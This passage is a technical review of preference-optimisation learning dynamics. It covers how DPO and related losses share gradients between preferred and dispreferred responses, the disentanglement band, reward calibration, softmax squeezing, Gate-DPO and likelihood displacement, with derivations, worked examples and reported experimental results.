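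Yuan and colleagues prove a general version for responses that differ in one word. The probabilities of the words before the difference do not change, because their gradients are identical and cancel. The preferred word gains probability, and every shared word after it loses probability. The proof assumes that each shared word is more likely after the preferred opening than after the dispreferred one. They take this assumption from Pal and colleagues, who introduced DPOP. If the shared words were more likely after the dispreferred opening, they would gain probability in both responses, and the risk would be that the dispreferred response becomes more likely.

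Full carry-over between contexts is the extreme case of a shared representation. In a real network, only part of each update carries over, so the loss per shared word should be smaller. The dispreferred gradient is often longer, and the calculation still suggests that this is because the shared words are more surprising in the dispreferred context.

A shared opening can also cause harm. Its gradient cancels from the step, but the step can still change the opening's probability if that gradient overlaps with those of the contrasting words. Yuan and colleagues consider answers that differ only in their final word, in a model where only the last layer learns. The probabilities of both answers move in the same direction if the overlap between the opening and the contrast exceeds the squared length of the final hidden embedding, which is more likely when the opening is long.

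### Deriving the disentanglement band

The chain rule shows why so many preference losses share the same two directions. If a loss depends on the model only through the two log-probabilities, its step is proportional to

$$w^+g^+-w^-g^-,\qquad w^+=-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)},\qquad w^-=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} .$$

Chen and colleagues call these within-pair weights incentive coefficients. The signs of the two changes depend only on their ratio.

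To see this, let $r=w^+/w^-$, let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and let $\kappa=\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$. Assume that both weights are positive. Taking the inner product of the step with each gradient gives changes proportional to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{preferred:}\quad & w^-\lVert g^+\rVert^2\,(r-\rho\kappa),\\
\text{dispreferred:}\quad & w^-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\,\big(\rho r/\kappa-1\big).
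\end{aligned}
$$

If $\rho$ is zero or negative, the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls at every positive ratio. If $\rho$ is positive, which Chen and colleagues describe as typical in fine-tuning, the first expression is positive when $r>\rho\kappa$ and the second is negative when $r<\kappa/\rho$. Both goals succeed when

$$\rho\kappa<r<\frac{\kappa}{\rho}.$$

This interval is the disentanglement band. Its upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower edge, so its width on a logarithmic scale is $2\lvert\ln\rho\rvert$. The width is zero only when the cosine is 1. Reweighting an example leaves $r$ unchanged, so it cannot move a pair into the band.

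For example, gradients of length 10 and 12 with a cosine of 0.9 have squared lengths of 100 and 144 and an inner product of 108, so the band runs from 1.08 to 1.33. The table fixes the dispreferred weight at 1 and varies the preferred weight.

| Ratio $r$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −8 | −36 | +28 |
| 1.2 | +12 | −14.4 | +26.4 |
| 1.5 | +42 | +18 | +24 |
| 11 | +992 | +1,044 | −52 |

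Plain DPO, with its ratio of 1, falls just short of the band. A ratio of 1.2 fixes the displacement and leaves the gap almost as large as plain DPO does. Too much weight on the preferred response creates the opposite problem, and the gap begins to shrink beyond a ratio of 4.5. At a ratio of 11, the update resembles ordinary training on the preferred response, which in this example raises the dispreferred response even faster than the preferred one.

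### Where existing losses fall

For a single pair, many variants of DPO are different rules for choosing $r$. The formulas below follow derivations by Yuan and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. In the DIL-BCE formula, $\tilde z^+$ and $\tilde z^-$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities relative to the reference model. In the CPO formula, $m$ is the gap between the two log-probabilities.

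| Loss | Ratio $w^+/w^-$ |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | $1$ |
| SimPO | $\lvert y^-\rvert/\lvert y^+\rvert$ |
| CPO | $1+\lambda/\big(\beta\sigma(-\beta m)\big)$ |
| DPOP | $1+\lambda/\beta$ while the preferred response is below its starting value, otherwise $1$ |
| SPPO | $\big(1/\beta-\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big)/\big(1/\beta+\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)$ |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\tilde z^+)/\sigma(\tilde z^-)$ |

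CPO adds a term that directly rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred response. The gradient of this term is a multiple of $g^+$, so it only increases the preferred weight. If the term applies to the log-probability of the whole response, then with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ the ratio of the preferred to the dispreferred weight is above 11 at every margin. If the code instead averages the term over the tokens of a 200-token response, the effective $\lambda$ is 0.005 and the ratio is 1.1 when the two log-probabilities are equal. In both versions, the ratio grows as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one, because the gradient from the margin part of the loss shrinks while the added term's does not. Chen and colleagues observed CPO's ratio at or beyond the upper edge of the band, with both responses becoming more likely.

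DPOP makes the same kind of correction, but only conditionally. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50, which raises the ratio from 1 to more than 50 as soon as the correction switches on. For most pairs, the ratio probably skips the band. On TL;DR, the preferred responses became steadily more likely under both CPO and DPOP. This repairs displacement but does not ensure that the dispreferred responses become less likely.

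SPPO gives each response a fixed target, high for the preferred response and low for the dispreferred one, and penalises the squared distance from it. The ratio of the preferred response's weight to the dispreferred one's is moderate, for example 1.25 when $1/\beta=1000$ and the log-probabilities are −100 and −120. In the TL;DR experiments, SPPO raised the log-probabilities of preferred responses and lowered those of dispreferred ones.

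SimPO's ratio depends on the lengths of the two responses. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, so dividing by the number of tokens roughly evens out their sizes. This division helps most when the data has a strong length bias. For responses of equal length, SimPO has the same ratio as DPO, and on TL;DR the average log-probability per token fell for both responses.

DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, weights each response by how far its log-probability has moved since the start of training. If both log-probabilities have fallen by 2, DPO's ratio stays at 1 because the gap between them has not changed, while DIL-BCE's ratio rises to 7.4, which favours the preferred response until it recovers. If both have risen by 2, DIL-BCE's ratio drops to 0.14. This feedback probably explains why Chen and colleagues found DIL-BCE's ratio stable inside the band.

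However, separate terms for the two responses do not guarantee this result. DDRO, another loss with separate terms, fixes the preferred response's weight at 1 and lowers the dispreferred response's weight as that response becomes less likely. Its ratio was visibly outside the band on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish methods that change the threshold for the inner product, as all the losses in the table do, from methods that change the inner product itself. Raising $r$ makes the condition for the preferred response easier to meet and the condition for the dispreferred response harder to meet. Methods that work on individual tokens can change the inner product, for instance by leaving out the identical words that make it large. Chen and colleagues find the same distinction in their algebra, where a loss with token weights can keep DPO's ratio of 1 while changing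 the two gradients.

Older pipelines that train a separate reward model do not fit neatly into either group. The reward model's loss has the same entanglement, but the language model learns from its own samples rather than directly from the pairs. Yuan and colleagues leave open how the problem carries over.

### The centre of the band and the cost of overlap

Chen and colleagues show that the point farthest from both edges, on a logarithmic scale, is $r=\kappa$. At that ratio the two weighted gradients have equal length, and the step is proportional to

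$$u^+-u^-,\qquad u^+=\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert},\quad u^-=\frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}.$$

Yuan and colleagues had already proposed this update in 2024, under the name normalised preference optimisation, but did not test it. They chose it because it satisfies both conditions.

The update has the right signs at every cosine below 1, but it becomes inefficient as the cosine approaches 1. The vector $u^+-u^-$ has length $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, and its inner product with $u^+$ is $1-\rho$. Dividing one by the other gives the rise in the preferred response per unit of parameter movement:

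$$\lVert g^+\rVert\,\frac{1-\rho}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}=\lVert g^+\rVert\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

The dispreferred response falls by the same expression with $\lVert g^-\rVert$ in front. A step along $g^+$ raises the preferred response by $\lVert g^+\rVert$ per unit of movement, and the last column below gives the centre's rate as a fraction of $\lVert g^+\rVert$.

| Cosine | Upper edge ÷ lower edge | Relative gain |
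|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.02 |

At a cosine of 0.99, raising the preferred response by a given amount requires moving the parameters about 14 times as far as it would if training ignored the dispreferred response. That extra movement can affect every other response the model can give. The approximation's error also grows with the square of the distance, so if the curvature is similar in both directions, the error for the same gain is about 200 times as large.

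A directional intervention would face the same limit. Let $v$ be any unit vector in parameter space. Measured in units of each gradient's length, moving along $v$ raises the preferred response by $\langle u^+,v\rangle$ and lowers the dispreferred one by $-\langle u^-,v\rangle$. The smaller of these gains cannot exceed their average, $\tfrac12\langle u^+-u^-,v\rangle$, which is at most $\tfrac12\lVert u^+-u^-\rVert=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The weights at the centre of the band already achieve this bound. So if the only aim is to raise one labelled response and lower the other, given the model's current gradients, well-chosen within-pair weights are as good as any small update of the same length. Reweighting can therefore help with this failure.

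In practice, the difficulty of the repair depends on how close typical cosines are to 1. Chen and colleagues found them far enough below 1 to leave a workable range in the models they trained, which had up to 7 billion parameters. The repair could be much harder for pairs that differ in only a word or two, such as corrected and uncorrected versions of a proof.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues based a method called reward calibration on the centre of the band. It works on top of an existing loss. At each step, it calculates the loss's current ratio $r$ and estimates $\kappa$ from the lengths of the two gradients. It then multiplies the preferred weight by $\sqrt{\kappa/r}$ and divides the dispreferred weight by the same factor, which changes the ratio to $\kappa$ and keeps the product of the weights the same. The value of the loss also stays the same, because the correction applies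 only to the gradient computation.

To save computation, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer, or from the last trainable adapter layers when most of the model is frozen. On Mistral-7B, the band computed this way closely matched the band computed from all trainable parameters. Running averages of the logarithms then smooth out the noise between steps. Training time rose by about 3% on Mistral-7B, and by 18% on Pythia-410M, where all the parameters were trainable.

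Because of the averaging, the correction follows recent pairs in general, not the current pair. A clipping rule keeps the corrected ratio within a range whose width depends on the current cosine. But the range is centred on the running average of $\kappa$, so a pair with an unusual length ratio can still fall outside its own band. The derivation also treats each pair in isolation, while a real step sums the updates from 32 pairs.

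The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt. The best became the preferred response, and a random one of the others became the dispreferred response. Training lasted one epoch. Without calibration, the ratios for DPO and IPO often dropped below the band on the Pythia models, and both responses became less likely, as the theory predicts. With calibration, the ratio was inside the band for more of the run, and it was more common for the preferred response to stay as likely as before while the dispreferred response became less likely. There were exceptions. For example, under CPO on Mistral-7B, both responses became less likely for short stretches although the ratio was mostly inside the band.

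Chen and colleagues also compared scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The averages below cover six benchmarks for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and four for Pythia-2.8B.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 |
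| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |

Most of the 12-point gain from calibrating DPO on Mistral-7B reflects a very weak uncalibrated run. A baseline that appears to be the model before preference training scored 36.13. Calibrated DPO scored about 0.3 points above this baseline, and uncalibrated DPO scored almost 12 points below it. When Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it.

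The weak DDRO run's scores are also odd. It scored 22.70 on ARC, whose science questions mostly have four options, and 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten. Both scores are close to guessing. Yet it scored 37.60 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, slightly above the baseline's 36.69. A model that had lost its general abilities would probably have done worse on math too. The run also had exactly the same scores as the DPO run on ARC, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Perhaps both models gave one default answer to multiple-choice questions, or perhaps something went wrong in the scoring. In either case, the 12 points are poor evidence for how much a better ratio helps in a normal run.

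The remaining results point to a small benefit. Excluding the two weak runs, calibration added an average of 0.10 points across the other five losses on Mistral-7B. It added an average of 0.34 points across seven losses on Qwen2.5-7B, which is well within the sampling error of these benchmarks, and 0.98 points across nine losses on Pythia-2.8B, including a 1.35-point drop for DDRO. The most encouraging result is from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares open-ended answers. Calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B won 70.56% of comparisons, while calibrated DIL-BCE, which already had a suitable ratio, was close to even at 51.43%.

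Unlike these benchmark scores, the probability curves measure displacement directly, and they give the band stronger support. A repair can work as intended on the labelled responses and make little difference to a model's score on science questions.

### Responses outside the pair

Two weights amount to one overall scale and one ratio. The scale sets how far the parameters move, and the ratio is the only thing left with which to choose a direction. For an unlabelled response $z$ with gradient $g_z$, the change is proportional to

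$$w^-\big(r\,\langle g_z,g^+\rangle-\langle g_z,g^-\rangle\big).$$

The harmful response in the three-response example overlapped only with the preferred response, so no positive ratio could stop it from becoming more likely. If $z$ overlaps positively with both the preferred and the dispreferred response, it becomes less likely only when $r$ is below $\langle g_z,g^-\rangle/\langle g_z,g^+\rangle$. That threshold may be below the lower edge of the band, and then any ratio that makes $z$ less likely also makes the preferred response less likely. Different unlabelled responses have different thresholds, but the same ratio applies to all of them.

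A high cosine makes these side effects larger relative to the intended change. Suppose that $z$ has a gradient as long as that of the preferred response. At the centre of the band, its change divided by the preferred response's gain is

$$\frac{\cos(g_z,g^+)-\cos(g_z,g^-)}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.99$, a difference of only 0.05 between the two cosines in the numerator makes $z$ rise five times as much as the preferred response. A developer who tracked only the labelled pair would see the preferred response rise and the dispreferred one fall, as intended.

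## The squeezing effect and the role of softmax

Two responses share features, and they also compete for probability because softmax makes the probabilities at each position add up to one. Either effect can make a preferred response less likely during training, so the two are easy to confuse. A failure that comes mainly from softmax is weak evidence that shared features prevent reweighting from fixing a problem.

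### Separating the two couplings

In the formula that Ren and Sutherland derive for a single gradient step, each coupling is a separate factor. Suppose the model trains on one token in a context $x_u$. To first order, its log-probabilities in another context $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u).$$

Here $G$ is the prediction gap, which equals $\pi-e_y$ for ordinary training on a token $y$. The similarity kernel $K$ represents the coupling through shared features, and the normalisation factor $A=I-\mathbf 1\pi^\top$ represents the coupling through softmax. Multiplying by $A$ subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each token's logit change, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit change exceeds that average.

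Both couplings are visible in supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains only on preferred responses. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the preferred response gained a little probability at first because they share features with it, then lost it as competition for probability outweighed that effect. Versions with shuffled words, which share few of those features, lost probability throughout.

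### Pushing down an unlikely token

Preference training also lowers the probability of some tokens, which reverses the sign of $G$. A step of size $s$ against token $y$ lowers its logit by $s(1-p_y)$ and raises the logit of every other token $j$ by $s\,p_j$, so the logit of the most likely of these other tokens rises most.

The table shows one such step, with $s=1$, for an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

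| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, raises A's probability by 0.106. Only 0.016 of that comes from D. The other 0.090 comes from B and C, which the update did not target. This is the squeezing effect. Pushing down A instead raises all the other tokens. If all four tokens start at 0.25, pushing down D also raises each of the others, to 0.297.

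For small steps, a token $j$ other than the pushed one changes by

$$\Delta\ln p_j\approx s\,(p_j-T),\qquad T=\sum_k p_k^2-p_y .$$

Tokens with a probability above the threshold $T$ gain probability, and those below it lose probability. When the update pushes down D, the threshold is 0.517, so only A gains. When it pushes down A, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. $T$ is higher when the distribution is more peaked or the pushed token is less likely. $T$ does not depend on the step size, so reweighting this update alone cannot change which tokens lose.

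Ren and Sutherland prove that, for steps of any size, the token being pushed down becomes less likely and the most likely of the other tokens becomes more likely. They describe the rest of the effect as trends, which the threshold also explains. Their proof is for multiclass logistic regression, a classifier with fixed features and one trainable layer, and they reproduce the effect with 50 classes and five features. Squeezing within a single prediction therefore doesn't require a deep shared representation.

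### How squeezing reaches the preferred response

The preferred and dispreferred responses are different texts, so squeezing caused by training on the dispreferred response needs some way to affect the preferred one. At the first token where they differ, both responses have the same context, so the $\pi$ terms in their gradients cancel. With fixed features, only the logits of the two labelled tokens change. If C is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one, a unit step raises the probability of C from 0.08 to 0.19 and lowers that of A, the most likely token, from 0.70 to 0.62. Squeezing would instead lower C and raise A.

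After that position the contexts differ, and a push on a dispreferred token can reach the preferred response only through $K$. If the contexts shared no features, the preferred response would be unaffected. The damage to preferred responses therefore requires both shared features, which carry the push across, and softmax, which determines which tokens lose probability. Ren and Sutherland leave to future work a full analysis of how the upward and downward pushes interact.

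Chen and colleagues explain squeezing differently, as the result of gradient entanglement, with too much weight on the dispreferred gradient. The two explanations are more compatible than they look. With frozen embeddings, the inner product for a token $a$ in one context and a different token $b$ in another is

$$\big(\langle\pi,\pi'\rangle-\pi'_a-\pi_b\big)\,\langle h,h'\rangle .$$

Suppose both contexts give the same third token a probability of 0.8, and $a$ and $b$ have a probability of 0.02 in each. The first factor is then about 0.6. The gradients of $a$ and $b$ overlap because, under softmax, raising the probability of either word mostly means lowering that of the third token. Pushing one word down therefore also pushes the other down, so softmax can cause gradient entanglement even where the responses have no words in common. If the two words hold most of the probability, as they presumably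 did in the sentiment task, the factor is negative.

### Where the probability goes during DPO

Ren and Sutherland found that during DPO nearly all the responses they tracked eventually became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, while that of the preferred response had risen only from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. Each token was predicted from the preferred text before it, not from the other tokens chosen this way, so together they do not form a response the model would write. But their rise shows that the model's predictions became far more peaked, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

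Shared features also had a visible effect in the same runs. The probability of rephrased versions of the dispreferred response fell faster than that of rephrased versions of the preferred one, although the model had trained on neither. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes predictions more peaked, also sped up the decline during DPO.

One remedy that follows directly from the theory is to fine-tune the model on both responses of each pair before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland tried this, and after four epochs of DPO, their model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, the same model had lost to the baseline under both judges. The remedy adds training data instead of changing a weight. Sampling both responses from the current model should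 help for a similar reason, since a model rarely generates responses to which it assigns very low probability.

### A gate on the dispreferred response

If the damage comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely, a simpler remedy is to stop pushing them down. DPO's scalar $c$ already reduces the push, because it shrinks as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that this reduction is often too weak for "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the model already gives low probability. It attributes squeezing to the unregulated gradient of the dispreferred response, not to preference training as such.

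Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce that gradient according to how unlikely the response has become. Their method, Gate-DPO, computes a statistic $s$ from the probabilities of the dispreferred response's tokens. The sequence-level version uses their geometric mean, and the token-level version uses their 10th percentile. The gate is

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big),$$

and the loss for a pair is

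$$\mathcal L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-g\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The sequence-level version sets $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$. A geometric mean of 0.2 gives a gate of 0.99, so the update is almost plain DPO. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. The training code treats $g$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so training does not push the model to lower the loss by changing the gate.

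Gate-DPO is a form of within-pair weighting. It weights the preferred gradient in proportion to $c$ and the dispreferred gradient in proportion to $gc$, so the ratio of the two weights is $1/g$. The gate also slows the growth of the margin inside the loss, which keeps $c$ larger for longer. In runs on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, over the first 4,500 examples, the average $c$ fell by 43.5% under DPO and by 24.8% under sequence-level gating.

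Mouiche and Bahi trained the model on about 5,000 pairs for five epochs, starting from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. The table gives average changes in log-probability from that checkpoint. The margin is the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses.

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
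| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

A change of −11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, while a change of +1.17 makes it about three times as likely. The gate reduces DPO's margin by roughly 40%, but most of the lost margin came from making already very unlikely responses even less likely.

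The comparison with IPO is the most informative, because IPO and sequence-level gating reached the same margin. IPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight, so for a single pair it can only change how far the model moves. That alone avoids most of DPO's damage, perhaps much as stopping DPO early would. At the same margin, the gate's unequal weights leave preferred responses 2.1 units higher than IPO does, and unrelated responses 6.4 units higher.

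DPO-Shift also reduces the influence of the dispreferred response, but it applies the same scheduled coefficient to every pair. Its results are close to DPO's, though this may be due more to the schedule than to global coefficients in general, since a coefficient near one would change little. Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each response's log-probability towards a target, here 5 units above its starting value for the preferred response and 5 below for the dispreferred one. The pull on the dispreferred response weakens as its log-probability nears the target and reverses once it passes the target. Cal-DPO's weights thus depend on the model's current state, like the gate's, and its results are similar.

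Fine-tuning on both responses before DPO helped much less here than in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. Preferred responses still fell by 12.20 units, although unrelated ones fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55.

So a scalar that depends on the model's current state repairs much of this failure without a new direction. It works in a language model because the preferred gradient keeps its full weight, so the upward push outweighs the reduced downward push. Mouiche and Bahi also tested a gate in logistic regression, but that test contains only the downward push, so a gate of 0.38 just makes the step smaller. In the four-token example, A would rise to 0.745 instead of 0.806, and B and C would still lose probability.

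The signs in these results are more reliable than the exact sizes. In a separate sweep over values of $\tau$, with what Mouiche and Bahi describe as the same training budget, DPO lowered preferred responses by only 4.84 units and sequence-level gating raised them by 3.50. Differences of a few tenths between Cal-DPO and gating therefore mean little. Gating raised the probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. However, gating was not always needed to avoid a large drop. On LLaMA-7B, an older open model from Meta, plain DPO changed preferred responses by −0.06 on Anthropic-HH and +1.13 on UltraFeedback.

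There is little evidence yet that gating improves the answers themselves. Mouiche and Bahi asked two language models to judge answers to 30 prompts, twice for each comparison, and reported win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% for the gated models. Sixty either-or judgments could not produce either of those percentages, and with so few prompts, a win rate in the fifties could be due to chance. Both the gated and ungated models often gave answers that fell into repetitive loops, which Mouiche and Bahi attribute to the small training budget.

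### When the dispreferred response is still likely

The gate $g$ depends only on the probability of the dispreferred response, so it cannot account for how much that response's gradient overlaps with the preferred response's gradient. If the dispreferred response is still likely, $g$ is close to one and the update is nearly the same as in plain DPO.

For the earlier pair with a disentanglement band from 1.08 to 1.33, the sequence-level gate produces a ratio inside the band only while the geometric mean of the dispreferred token probabilities is between about 0.12 and 0.15. Above that range the preferred response becomes less likely, and below it the dispreferred response becomes more likely.

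Suppose the dispreferred response has 100 tokens and starts with a geometric mean token probability of 0.5. It must lose about 120 units of log-probability before the gate begins to help. If the gradients stayed the same, the preferred response would lose about 27 units by then. Real gradients change during training, so this figure only illustrates how late the gate can take effect. A higher $\tau$ would start the correction sooner but also weaken the push against dispreferred responses that the model still often gives.

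The opposite error appears in the experiments. On LLaMA-7B, the dispreferred response fell by 0.88 units without token-level gating and rose by 0.08 with it. When the model had first trained on both responses, the dispreferred response rose by 0.15 units without the gate and by 2.17 with it. Mouiche and Bahi attribute such rises to the overlap between the two response gradients, which means the ratio $1/g$ is above the upper edge of the band. A weight that also accounted for the measured overlap, as Chen and colleagues' calibration does, could correct this.

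Like any other within-pair weighting, the gate cannot stop the harmful response in the three-parameter example from rising. It would make the rise larger, because it keeps the preferred gradient active for longer. The measurements of unrelated responses would probably not show this, because they cover answers to other prompts, arbitrary sentences and shuffled words, few of which are likely to resemble the preferred response as closely as a harmful near-match would.

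## When probability moves to responses nobody labelled

If training makes the preferred response less likely, the lost probability often goes to responses that appear in no training pair. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. If the preferred response is a refusal, a shift to a reworded refusal would be benign and a shift to an answer that complies with a dangerous request would be catastrophic, but the probabilities of the labelled pair look the same in both cases.

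### One prompt and two one-word answers

Each run of the simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues used a single prompt and two one-token answers. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to accept or reject as something it would say. The researchers first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on one-word answers to 1,000 such prompts. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeated this for ten prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

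| Model | Training pair | Fall in the preferred token | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No | Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
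| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the table is harmless, because when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability went to lower-case "yes" and to versions with a leading space. The catastrophic cases are the three pairs whose answers have similar meanings. For example, training on a preference for "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

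These figures record the largest fall between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. For Llama-3-8B, "Yes" gained 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so 0.99 was a peak and not the starting point. By step 100 the variants of "Yes" had gained a combined 0.97, which left almost nothing for "Yes" itself. The catastrophic gains were mostly temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, in all eight stable runs, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to variants of "No". For Gemma-2B on "No" over "Never", and Llama-3-8B on "Sure" over "Yes", the preferred token dipped during training but finished more than 0.8 above where it began. Those two cases would not count as displacement under the formal definition, which compares the start of training with the end.

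Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, responses with many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The experiment still shows that none of these is necessary, because displacement happened in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example with one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues also found it in models that skipped the fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, tokens with a different meaning gained probability in two of the six combinations of model and pair. With IPO in place of DPO, they gained in four, although in Gemma-2B the preferred token's probability fell by 0.03 or less.

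### How "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

With one-token answers, the two responses follow the same prompt and share one hidden embedding $h$. In the simplified analysis by Razin and colleagues, where $h$ is a free parameter, its gradient for the pair is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, so each step moves $h$ along

$$W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}.$$

The logit of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$, where $W_z$ is the token's row of $W$. Tokens with the largest inner products gain the most, whether or not they resemble the preferred token.

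An invented example with two-dimensional rows shows how this can favour the opposite answer. The first coordinate represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "No" at $(-2,0)$, "Never" at $(-3,1)$ and "Yes" at $(2,0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1,-1)$, which points towards less emphasis but also towards more agreement, because "Never" is lower on agreement than "No". Moving $h$ in that direction raises the logit of "Yes".

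The step also changes the rows themselves, adding $h$ to the preferred token's row and subtracting it from the dispreferred token's. This always helps the preferred token. If $h=(0,-1)$, the model gives "No" and "Yes" a probability of 0.42 each and "Never" 0.16. To first order, a step of size one has these effects:

| Token | Logit change from moving $h$ | Logit change from its own row | Change in log-probability |
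|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | −2 | +1 | −0.65 |
| Never | −4 | −1 | −4.65 |
| Yes | +2 | 0 | +2.35 |

The last column shows each logit change minus the probability-weighted average change, as softmax requires. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 4, so the loss falls, but most of the probability goes to "Yes".

If $h$ stays fixed, only the second effect remains and "No" gains 0.73. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that with one prompt, one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the preferred token never becomes less likely. They use this result to argue against the view that the squeezing effect alone explains displacement. So this failure depends on the model changing an internal state that all the possible answers share.

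Measurements of real unembedding rows fit the account only loosely. For Gemma-2B's "No" and "Never", the difference vector has a component of length 0.16 along the row for "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it, so training moves the hidden state almost entirely perpendicular to the row for "No". However, the perpendicular component was larger for all six pairs in the experiment, including the three with only benign gains. A large perpendicular component therefore shows that probability can go to an unrelated token, but it doesn't show that the token will be a bad one.

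### What weights can do about the third answer

Weighting an example multiplies every number in the last column of the table by the same factor. A weight of 5 gives −3.2, −23.2 and +11.8, so no positive weight makes "Yes" fall.

With only one pair, this argument extends beyond a single step. In the limit of small steps, the parameters always move in the direction $g^+-g^-$, and the weight sets only the speed. Every positive weight therefore sends the model along the same path. Replacing DPO with IPO does not change the path either, as long as IPO's scalar stays positive. But a path can bend. "Yes" rose and then fell in OLMo-1B, so a larger weight, like a longer run, could carry a model past the point where "Yes" is most likely. The weight determines where on the path training stops, and the geometry determines which answers are rising at each point. (The experiments used RMSProp, an optimiser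 that rescales each coordinate much as Adam does, so they match this picture only approximately.)

Within-pair weights do better in the invented example. Call the ratio of the preferred to the dispreferred weight $r$. Working out the inner products of the full gradients gives these changes, up to a common positive factor:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No:}\quad & 2.91\,r-3.56\\
\text{Never:}\quad & 3.56\,r-8.20\\
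\text{Yes:}\quad & -4.22\,r+6.58
\end{aligned}
$$

"No" rises when $r$ exceeds 1.22, "Never" falls when $r$ is below 2.31, and "Yes" falls when $r$ exceeds 1.56. All three happen at a ratio of 2. "Yes" competes directly with "No" here, so pushing harder on "No" eventually lowers "Yes".

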